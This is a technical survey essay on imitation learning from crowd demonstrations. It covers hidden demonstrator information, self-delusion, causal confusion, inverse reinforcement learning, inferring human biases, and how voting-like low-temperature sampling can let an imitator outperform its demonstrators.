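Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that, for each observation, the ideal imitator averages the demonstrator's action probabilities over all the situations that look the same to the imitator. The resulting policy can score much lower than the best one possible with the imitator's information. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first earns 1 point but opens only with a fixed code, which the agent could discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points,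 and their order changes every time. A teacher who knows the order always opens the door that earns 2 points. The imitator doesn't know the order, so it picks one of those three at random, loses two thirds of a point on average and never tries the code.

In the Minecraft project, imitation gave reinforcement learning the early successes it needed. Here imitation would hinder it, because the agent would have to unlearn the habit it had copied before it could find the code by chance. Weihs and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the teacher's action from what the student sees. The student mainly copies the teacher where this network predicts confidently, and mainly learns from rewards elsewhere. This worked better than imitation or reinforcement learning alone on their tasks, but it requires a reward function and an environment to practise in.

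### Demonstrators who have to search

In the house-search studies, the shortest-route software had the target's location, like the demonstrator who knows where the cup is, while the Mechanical Turk workers had to search for the target.

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) deliberately withheld information from some demonstrators. People used a 3D mouse to make a robot arm insert a peg into a hole of the same shape, while watching through cameras on the robot's wrist. For some of them, software masked the hole in the video, so they had to try different angles until the peg went in. On most shapes, their recordings were 1.5 to 3 times as long as those of people who could see the hole. The stored videos had no mask, so the hole was visible in the training data for both imitators.

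| Success rate of the imitator | Demonstrators saw the hole | Software masked the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Square peg (in training) | 71% | 96% |
| Star peg (in training) | 67% | 96% |
| Plus-shaped peg (new) | 20% | 100% |
| Oval peg (new) | 17% | 96% |

Each figure comes from only 24 attempts, but the differences on the new shapes are far too large to be due to chance. An imitator trained on two shapes can learn the correct angle for each, but this doesn't help with a third shape, whereas trying angles until one works helps with any shape.

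The team also derived a limit on the imitator's shortfall, which includes a term proportional to √(*I*/*m*), where *I* is how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and *m* is the number of different tasks in the recordings. Cutting *I* to a quarter reduces this term as much as recording four times as many tasks. But demonstrators who know too little often fail at the task. When Zisselman and colleagues covered the video with heavy random noise instead of a mask, people completed only 58% of their attempts, and the imitator's success with the plus-shaped peg fell back to 21%.

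The way a crowd project has people control a robot determines, intentionally or not, whether they can use information the imitator lacks. The café visitors who controlled the ALOHA robot stood beside it and could see details that its cameras may have missed. Workers who control a robot through its own camera can't rely on anything outside the camera's view.

### Treating a guess as evidence

An imitator that remembers its past actions can also mistake its choice of door for evidence of where the cup is. In the recordings, a person who went left always found the cup there, so having gone left predicts a cup. The robot chose at random, but a model that doesn't distinguish its own actions from the demonstrator's will still predict a cup behind the door it chose.

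Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this *self-delusion*. They use two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. The chance that box 1 contains the prize, after someone has opened it, is

P(prize | opened 1) = 1 × P(prize in 1 | opened 1) + 0 × P(prize in 2 | opened 1)

Given that box 1 was opened, the probability that it holds the prize is 1 if the expert opened it, but still ½ if the model opened it at random. A model trained only to predict the recordings will answer 1 in both cases.

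They also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating the expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Its estimate of the chance that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the model counts its own pull as an expert's, the estimate rises to 33%, because an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a loss is only three times as likely on a bad arm. In one run of 20 rounds, a model that made this mistake pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five times.

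The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, which means the model learns from their results but not from the fact that it chose them. With this change, the model ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three runs, while without it the model settled on a wrong arm in two of three.

To train a model this way, Ortega and colleagues let it act and ask an expert who knows the hidden fact what the expert would have done at each point. This closely resembles DAgger. If the robot choosing between two doors walks into the empty room, the expert, who knows where the cup is, will label that view "turn back". The robot will still guess in the hallway, but it now has examples of what to do after a wrong guess.

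They couldn't find a general way to do this with fixed recordings. If the robot goes left but the person in the recording went right, the recording doesn't show what the robot would see next. A recording in which the person went left doesn't help either, because the cup was on the left that day.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, agree that a larger model or more of the same data won't solve the problem. They proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results does solve it, at least in the limit. After enough attempts, the data include many left turns that ended in an empty room, so turning left no longer predicts a cup. The same problem can occur in text, when a language model guesses the author of a paper and then treats the guess as established.

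Self-delusion does little harm if the observations soon reveal what the demonstrator knew. If the doors were glass, the robot could see the cup from the hallway and would not have to guess where it was.

### Which hidden causes matter

Some hidden information is harmless. Suppose left-handed workers pick up a cup with the robot's left arm, right-handed workers use the right arm, and the two groups succeed equally often. The recordings don't include handedness, but a policy that uses each arm as often as the workers did will do as well as they did.

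*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when imitation is possible despite hidden causes. The method starts with a diagram of what influences what, which someone has to draw from knowledge of the task. The imitator can match the demonstrator's results if what it observes rules out any hidden link between the demonstrator's choice and the outcome, apart from the effect of the choice itself. Handedness can stay hidden because it affects the choice of arm but not whether that arm succeeds. If the location of the cup is hidden, the condition is not met, because the location affects both which door the demonstrator opens and whether a cup is behind it.

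An imitator can fail when it learns to drive from drone videos of a motorway. The videos show where the cars are and how fast they are going, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also uses. In a simplified version, the correct action depends on whether two yes-or-no facts match, and the drone records only one of them. The driver always scores 1, while a policy that takes each action exactly as often as the driver did in the recordings scores 0.5.

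If the diagram fails the test, it can't guarantee that a policy matching the demonstrator exists, but Zhang and colleagues show that patterns in the recorded data sometimes make imitation possible anyway. Likewise, the guarantee in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that behaviour cloning can match the expert holds only when no hidden factor of this kind is present.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) looks for the best available policy when the imitator can't match the demonstrator exactly. It separates causes that only the demonstrator sees from noise that nobody sees. In its airline pricing example, staff know about holidays and events that the dataset leaves out, but the recorded prices also move with operating costs that the staff didn't know when they set their profit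 margins.

Data like these can badly mislead a program that tries to work out the best price for itself. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, points out that prices and sales both rise during holidays, so the program may conclude that higher prices cause higher sales. An imitator may still do well, because it copies people who already took the holidays into account. It has to separate their decisions from the noise, though:

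recorded action = intended action + noise

A record of recent events helps the imitator infer what the demonstrator knew. But if noise in the demonstrator's actions lasts for several steps, the record also predicts that noise, and ordinary behaviour cloning copies it along with the intended behaviour. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise is unrelated to anything more than *k* steps earlier. They train the policy so that its errors average zero given only that older history, which can't predict the current noise.

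In simulations of ticket pricing and three walking robots, this method outperformed ordinary cloning and methods that handled only one of the two hidden causes. Its advantage shrank as *k* grew, because older history contains less information about the present. The method requires noise that adds to the action and a good estimate of *k*, which the data generally can't confirm. It also can't recover knowledge that didn't affect the recorded history, such as which of two closed doors has the cup behind it.

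### The brake light

Giving the imitator everything the demonstrator saw can also lead it to learn the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes for pedestrians, but the light is on in almost every picture of braking and is much easier to detect than a pedestrian.

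Suppose the light shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier, and a recording of 1,000 frames contains one stop of 50 frames. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it is 99.8% accurate on the recording. But a car that follows the rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

*Causal confusion* means basing actions on something that accompanies the demonstrator's choices without causing them. To test for it, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations of five simple control tasks and video games, with and without a record of the previous action. The networks given this record needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the record improved a network's predictions on demonstrations held out of training but lowered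 its score when it played the game.

The demonstrations in these tests came from software, and the researchers had deliberately added the misleading clue. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V, where the extra input was the car's recent path. The policy with this history predicted recorded actions better, but the policy without it drove nearly twice as far and needed less than half as many interventions. Park and Levine's results with extra history fit the same pattern.

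An engineer who suspects the dashboard light can cover it up, as Magne and colleagues did with the controller pictures in their game videos. de Haan and colleagues wanted a method for cases where nobody knows which input is misleading. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, which gives a different policy for each subset, and then chose between these policies in one of two ways:

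- **Trying them out.** The policies act, and software compares their total rewards. On the two simplest tasks, a few tens of attempts were enough to find the inputs that mattered.
- **Asking the expert.** The expert labels the situations in which the policies disagree most. On the same two tasks this took far fewer labels than DAgger, but it didn't work on the video games.

Both remedies need either a reward or an expert who is still available, and a fixed set of recordings provides neither. They also work best when each input represents one thing. For the games, another network first had to compress each picture into 30 to 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat.

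### More data and larger networks

The recordings contain evidence against the brake-light rule. In the first frame of each stop, a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. Such frames are rare, so a small dataset has few of them, and a network can ignore them with little increase in its training error. With more data and a better network, ordinary training might be enough to learn from them.

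Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, beginning with a miniature version of the brake-light problem. Each network received a signal for an obstacle, a signal for the brake light and three random numbers. Deeper networks learned more quickly to brake for the obstacle. The simplest network made no progress, although it could represent the correct rule.

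The team then trained game-playing policies with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of human play. These policies receive their own past key presses as well as the pictures. Removing the key presses would prevent the policy from copying them, but the team found that including them made play look more human because the policy held keys down for a natural length of time.

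To measure how much a policy relied on the pictures, the researchers replaced about half of them with pictures from other scenes in the same game and left the key presses unchanged. A policy that mostly repeats its last action would barely change its predictions after this swap. The predictions changed more in larger models and in models trained on more data, so scale made the policies less dependent on their own past actions.

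This is good evidence that scale reduces causal confusion, but not that it removes it. A policy could still be confused whatever its score, because the test doesn't measure which part of the picture the policy uses. For example, a policy that braked only in response to a dashboard light could score well, since the light is part of the picture.

A larger network also didn't help with the smallest dataset, which had about 30 million frames. At 20 frames a second, that is roughly 420 hours of play, more than RoboTurk and COBALT collected combined. Robot recordings and games differ too much for a direct comparison, but a crowdsourced robot dataset may well be too small for a larger network to help.

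## Why actions alone do not reveal goals

A demonstration records what a person did but not what they were trying to achieve. The missing goal matters only when an imitator can't copy the person exactly. It then has to do something different, and the recordings don't show which alternatives the person would have accepted.

### A robot that stacks slowly

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

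The person would presumably be happy with a slow stack. But the person never takes ten seconds to stack, so a robot that always does never matches their behavior. A robot that always fails is a closer imitation, because the person fails 5% of the time.

A standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, gives the same answer. From robot to person, it is

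divergence = Σ *q*(*x*) ln[*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)]

where *x* is an outcome, *q*(*x*) is how often the robot produces it and *p*(*x*) is how often the person does. For a robot that always fails, this is ln(1/0.05), or ln 20, which is about 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For a robot that ever stacks slowly, it is infinite, because *p* is zero for a slow stack.

Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the usual behaviour cloning loss, minimises the divergence in the other direction, from person to robot. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses this direction because it averages over the demonstrator's choices, as the recordings do. In the block-stacking example, this divergence is infinite for both robots because neither ever stacks the blocks in three seconds, so it can't distinguish the useful robot from the useless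 one.

Failing still gives a lower divergence than stacking slowly when the numbers are finite. Suppose the robot can stack fast only once in 1,000 attempts. The divergence from person to robot is 6.36 nats if it fails the rest of the time, and 6.40 if it splits the rest equally between failing and stacking slowly. Slow stacks never appear in the recordings, so any probability the robot gives them is taken from outcomes that do.

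A real imitator predicts individual movements and doesn't choose between whole outcomes, so it wouldn't deliberately knock the pile over. But it isn't trained to prefer a slow stack to a collapse either. Christiano suggests fixing this by having the robot maximise something, such as a person's rating of its actions or a reward inferred from the demonstrations.

### Working backwards to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the second approach. If software could infer from the recordings that the person wanted the blocks stacked, the robot could pursue that goal at its own speed. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as finding the unknown reward function for which the observed behaviour is optimal.

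Many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the demonstrator's own.

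Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose one reward function gives a robot points for finding a chair, and another does the same but adds five points when the robot enters the kitchen and removes them when it leaves or the attempt ends. If the robot starts outside the kitchen, the extra points always cancel out, so the best route is the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that behaviour in a single environment can never rule out such adjustments. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour does not determine the rewards for anything the demonstrator never reaches.

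More varied demonstrations can reduce the ambiguity about a demonstrator's goals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve it if the demonstrator's choices are random in a particular, known way. Demonstrations by people who value the future to different degrees can also resolve it.

### Matching a driver without knowing the goal

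Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the true reward. They assumed that it is a weighted sum of features that software can measure, such as collisions and time spent in each lane. If μ(π) lists the totals of these features for a policy π, with later steps counting for less, and *w* lists the unknown weights, the policy's expected total reward is *w*·μ(π). Writing μ_E for the demonstrator's totals,

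|*w*·μ(π) − *w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

provided the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1. A robot whose totals are close to the demonstrator's will therefore earn nearly the same reward, whatever the weights are.

Their algorithm looks for reward weights under which the demonstrator scores clearly higher than every policy tried so far. It then trains a new policy by reinforcement learning to maximise the resulting reward, and repeats these two steps until no weights put the demonstrator ahead of all the policies by more than a small margin.

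To test the algorithm, one of the researchers drove a simulated car along a busy motorway for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions, and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five styles. It gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one.

The other styles show how little the weights may reveal about motives. One driver returned to the road to hit cars in the right-hand lane, and another stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. Both had a collision total of 0.06. The algorithm gave collisions a positive weight in both cases (0.108 and 0.009), although the second driver had no wish to hit anything. This doesn't contradict Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which covers only the policy's performance.

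The guarantee also requires a robot that can match the demonstrator's totals. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, Christiano imagines a video game player who sometimes collects a star, which the robot can't learn to do. The algorithm may identify stars as what distinguishes the person from the robot. The robot then tries to collect stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the player's score in another way. Christiano suggests that the player should notice this and stop collecting stars, so that the demonstrations show only what the robot can do. This is practical with one attentive expert, but much harder with hundreds of workers who never see the robot's attempts.

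### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

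Suppose a worker walks to a chair and stops. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward | Why the worker goes to the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | *R*, which favours reaching the chair | The worker wants to get there |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst action | −*R*, which penalises reaching the chair | The worker wants to avoid it and gets everything wrong |
| Indifferent, producing the same policy for any reward | Anything, including zero | The worker would go there regardless |

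The second explanation works because the planner −*p* treats every reward as its opposite, so applying −*p* to −*R* gives the same policy as applying *p* to *R*. The third works for any policy and any reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the software knows what the person would do in every situation. Watching the worker in another house would add nothing, since all three explanations predict the same actions there too. This problem is harder than the kitchen example, where extra environments could help because Cao and colleagues knew how the demonstrator turned rewards into choices.

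If a robot acts on its conclusion, the consequences could be severe. Whatever policy it adopts, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

Christiano had made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He argued that even with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, working out what the person wants would still be an open problem. An accurate model of the person's behaviour only lets a machine copy the person. To do better, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair" because it determines what the machine should do differently.

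### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that the theory that a worker is anti-rational is hardly more complicated than the theory that the worker is rational. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

Any program that contains the true pair can calculate the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn that policy into an indifferent planner with a reward of zero. So

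length of the indifferent pair ≤ length of the true pair + *c*

where *c* is the length of the extra lines. Reversing the signs of the true planner and reward takes only a few lines too. A preference for short programs therefore gives little reason to reject either explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably much longer than the indifferent one, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. The indifferent pair doesn't, since someone with no preferences can't make a mistake. A complete account of how people plan would need to include many details like those from one experiment, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

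This part of the argument is a conjecture and is less convincing. The behaviour is complicated, and if flawed planning towards real goals produces it, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain the true pair. The indifferent pair would then be slightly longer. Even so, the version with both signs reversed would be almost as short as the true one, and which of the two was shorter could depend on the programming language.

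People still infer each other's goals all the time. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* says they solve this ill-posed problem from sparse data, effortlessly and without being aware of it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they behave, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. For example, someone watching the worker will assume that a person who walks to a chair probably wants to reach it. The theorem doesn't establish how many such assumptions a machine would need.

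### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make very few assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then assumed either that the software knows the person's reward function for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They tested this on simulated demonstrators in small mazes with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some demonstrators planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged how likely they were to slip. Each type also had a noisy version, which chose better actions more often than worse ones but did not always choose the best. Researchers call this pattern *Boltzmann rationality*, and many methods assume it.

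The software inferred a reward function from 8,000 demonstrations, and the team measured how well an optimal planner would do by maximising that function. In every case in the table, a neural network modelled the demonstrator's planner.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown biases, but known rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations | 89.5% |
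| Unknown biases, but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown biases and nothing else | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theorem's effect in practice. Without a starting assumption that people plan fairly well, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, yet this version predicted what the demonstrators would do in new mazes better than the version in the row above. For optimal demonstrators, its predictions were right 72.4% of the time, against 63.6%. Someone choosing between the two versions by prediction accuracy alone would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted.

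With either of the two added assumptions, learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network was a poor substitute for exact planning. For optimal demonstrators, an exact planner that assumed optimality achieved 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards achieved 86.9%. The exact planner did better than the network even for demonstrators who were biased but not noisy, though it failed badly for some of the noisy ones, with scores as low as 8.7%.

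Real people are both biased and noisy, so these results support learning their biases, at least in principle. But all the demonstrators were simulated, and the researchers call it a strong assumption that a person has the same biases on every task.

### When mistakes are informative

Biases can sometimes make goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned far enough ahead merged between two cars whether or not they cared much about speed. Short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed and merged normally if they cared less, so only their actions showed how much they cared about speed.

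Identifying the right one of the four possible reward functions would provide ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of information. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead provided 0.70 nats, enough to narrow four possibilities to two, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead provided 0.004. In simpler simulated worlds, all but one of the kinds of irrationality the team tested could, in the right degree, be more informative than perfect rationality.

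Software can infer an irrational person's goals from their actions only if it knows how the person is irrational. When it wrongly treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. But its model of the bias didn't have to be perfect. Knowing that a driver was short-sighted often helped a lot, even when the software misjudged how short-sighted the driver was.

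Chan and colleagues' result doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it assumes that the software starts with at least a roughly correct model of the planner. The result does suggest that research on how people make mistakes would be useful. For example, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) models people who confuse their goal with a similar one, plan badly or act by accident, and compares the model's inferences with people's judgements in puzzles and block-stacking tasks.

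### How wrong a model can be

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much its errors affect the reward inferred from people's actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They too proved that tiny biases can cause huge errors, but only by constructing a demonstrator whose peculiarities fall exactly on the recorded actions. For better-behaved demonstrators, they proved that

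expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / *c*) × average divergence between the person and the model

where *c* measures how sharply the data favour one reward over others. Halving the error in the human model halves this limit. The main condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. This sounds reasonable, but the researchers found a simple navigation problem that violates it. In their experiments, which included recordings of people playing a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

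The two conclusions are compatible because Skalse and Abate consider what could go wrong in general, while Hong and colleagues rule out the most awkward cases. Hong and colleagues also assume that the right model would identify a single reward, so their limit doesn't address the problem of opposite goals.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person who is slightly mistaken about the task. If a reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward works about as well in a new environment as the person would. The theory doesn't cover perfectly consistent demonstrators, or people whose biases can't be explained by any reward close to the true one.

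Missing information can also make a sensible person look irrational. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a doctor's decision may look poor only because the dataset lacks something the doctor saw. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. The same problem arises with the demonstrator who knows which door hides the cup, because in the recording the choice looks like a lucky guess.

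Long-term goals are especially easy to misread. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boredom correctly predicts what they do on 99 of the 100 days. The correct theory would predict all 100, but a small error in its details could bring its accuracy below 99%. Software that selects the theory with the most accurate predictions would then select the wrong one.

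Another simulation tested software that infers a person's goals from her actions. Alice has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last day. After she had waited six days, software that modeled her as rational, apart from some random errors, assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. Software that allowed for procrastination never reached that conclusion.

### What a crowd wants

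Crowd workers often have goals besides the stated task. Someone who receives a fixed fee per search earns twice as much an hour by finishing each search in one minute instead of two. Many of the café visitors who spent extra time on the bagged sweets probably enjoyed the challenge. But software that treated time spent as a sign of preference might infer that people prefer sweets from bags.

An imitator that only reproduces behaviour doesn't need to know the workers' motives. Similarly, when inferred rewards are used as an aid to imitation, they need only be useful, as Skalse and Abate (2024) say in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The motives matter once a robot starts to maximise a reward inferred from the workers' behaviour.

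Suppose there are two routes to a chair. The short one passes close to a vase, and the long one avoids it. Seventy of 100 workers take the short route because they want to finish quickly, and 30 take the long one to protect the vase. A behaviour cloning policy would take the short route 70% of the time. Software that treats the crowd as one Boltzmann-rational person assumes that

probability of an action ∝ exp(value of the action)

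so it concludes that the short route is worth ln(70/30), or about 0.85, more than the long one. A robot that maximises this reward takes the short route every time. It has turned the majority's hurry, which came from the way the requester paid them, into a rule that the vase doesn't matter.

Modeling each worker's goals separately would be more accurate, but each worker may provide only a few minutes of data. Steinhardt and Evans point out that short snapshots of many people are a poor way to learn about individuals. Two people who act differently at the same moment may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan. Workers also improve with practice, but most methods assume that a person's policy stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead infers preferences from someone who is still learning.

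A requester has an advantage over someone watching strangers because the requester chose the task. If the instruction was to find a chair, the requester can rule out the theory that the workers were trying to avoid chairs. The instruction also provides something like the known rewards that Shah and colleagues used to learn people's biases. But it doesn't cover the vase, because nobody writes down everything a careful worker would avoid.

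Varying the pay could help separate the workers' motives from the task. If a requester paid a random half of the workers by the hour and the rest by the search, and the hourly workers passed the vase less often, the difference would be due to how they were paid. The comparison wouldn't detect motives common to both groups, such as boredom.

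## Whether an imitator can outperform its demonstrators

Crowd workers' recordings contain haste, slips and odd habits as well as skill, and behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce all of it. A perfect copy would therefore match its demonstrators' average score. Suppose three people record the same number of attempts at a task and succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. A policy that copies the group perfectly would succeed 60% of the time, which is twice the worst demonstrator's rate but well below the best's.

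Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that, for single decisions, the policy with the lowest loss can't outperform the best demonstrator. That policy gives each action the average of the demonstrators' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest. The proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to have recorded any given situation. If the best people recorded most of the hard situations, a policy could learn those from them and the rest from everyone, and might outperform every demonstrator.

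Most crowd projects discard failed attempts, which also raises the success rate an imitator can reach. If the three people's failures are left out of the training set, an agent that perfectly imitates the remaining attempts could succeed more than 60% of the time. It would still sometimes fail if some of the recorded successes were lucky guesses, and it would be as slow and roundabout as the people were.

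### Copying a program with more computing power

Many imitators fall far short of this ceiling. The house-search imitator succeeded 35.4% of the time when people managed 93.7%. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, tested whether larger networks and more data close such gaps. Their demonstrators were programs, which can play for as long as researchers want. For each of eight Atari games they trained one network by reinforcement learning, recorded about a billion steps of its play, and trained imitators of many sizes on the recordings. The best score for a given amount of computing *C* followed a curve of the form

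score = 1 / (*a* *C*^(−*g*) + *b*)

where *a*, *b* and *g* are constants fitted to each game. As *C* grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the score levels off at 1/*b*. For the Atari games this level was the demonstrator's own average score, and in seven of the eight the team trained imitators that reached it. The demonstrators varied in quality (the one for Breakout plays better than people do), and the ceiling moved with them.

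In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the imitators instead fell well short of their demonstrator. The demonstrator was AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules and averaged 17,274 points in the recordings. The team extended an existing dataset to about 55 billion steps, but the best imitator scored only 7,784, and the fitted curve levels off well below AutoAscend's score. This may be partly because the imitators lacked information that AutoAscend had, since it keeps track of the whole game. Their predictions kept improving as they were given more of the game's history, up to about 4,000 steps. Giving them the list of items the character was carrying also helped.

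The Atari results are good evidence that an agent trained only by imitation approaches its demonstrator's average performance when it has the same information as the demonstrator and enough computing power. They don't show what happens with a mixed crowd of demonstrators, because each imitator copied a single program.

### Taking a vote

An imitator can outperform the average demonstrator if it follows the majority instead of giving each answer as often as the crowd does. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five people, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

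A policy trained on a large crowd of workers learns probabilities that match how often the workers chose each action. Drawing an action at random from these probabilities reproduces a typical worker, mistakes included, whereas always taking the most probable action follows the crowd's most common choice. That choice can be right even when most workers are wrong. For example, if 30% of workers press the right key out of six and the rest divide evenly among the five wrong ones, each wrong key gets only 14%.

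Engineers control how closely a model follows the majority with a setting called *temperature*, written τ:

new probability of an action ∝ (old probability)^(1/τ)

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves a policy's probabilities unchanged. If a policy gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to going forward, left and right, the probability of going forward rises to 66% at τ = 0.5 and to 99.4% at τ = 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on chess and call it *transcendence*. They started from about a billion games on Lichess, a free chess website, and trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict game records character by character. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. None of them was given the rules or shown a board. The team rated each network from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program,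 set to three levels. A network lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. This is a large improvement for the first network, since a player with a 500-point lead should score about 95% under the usual rating formula. The improvement appeared only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

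Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for 20 moves and then give away the queen. Other weak players would blunder in different positions, so the majority avoids most of these blunders.

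The network trained on players up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated players compared with 2000-rated ones. The stronger players' moves did vary less, though the team could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, mostly openings and endgames. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size may be unable to play much better than 1500 without being given the board position, which would explain why two networks with different training data reached about the same level.

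The vote is also less literal than the theory suggests, because nearly every position after about move 15 is new. The network has no record of players' choices in a new position, so it has to generalise from similar ones. Zhang and colleagues stress that their result concerns removing errors. It isn't evidence that a model can find a move that no human expert would have thought of.

### When everybody makes the same mistake

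Voting cancels errors only if people make different ones. Suppose a fifth of the questions are trick questions, which each person gets right 30% of the time, and each person gets 80% of the others right. Each person is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of three is right 76% of the time, instead of the 78.4% it would reach if each person had a 70% chance on every question. On the trick questions alone, the majority is right 21.6% of the time, which is worse than a single person's 30%. As the crowd grows, its score approaches 80%, because it gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trick ones wrong.

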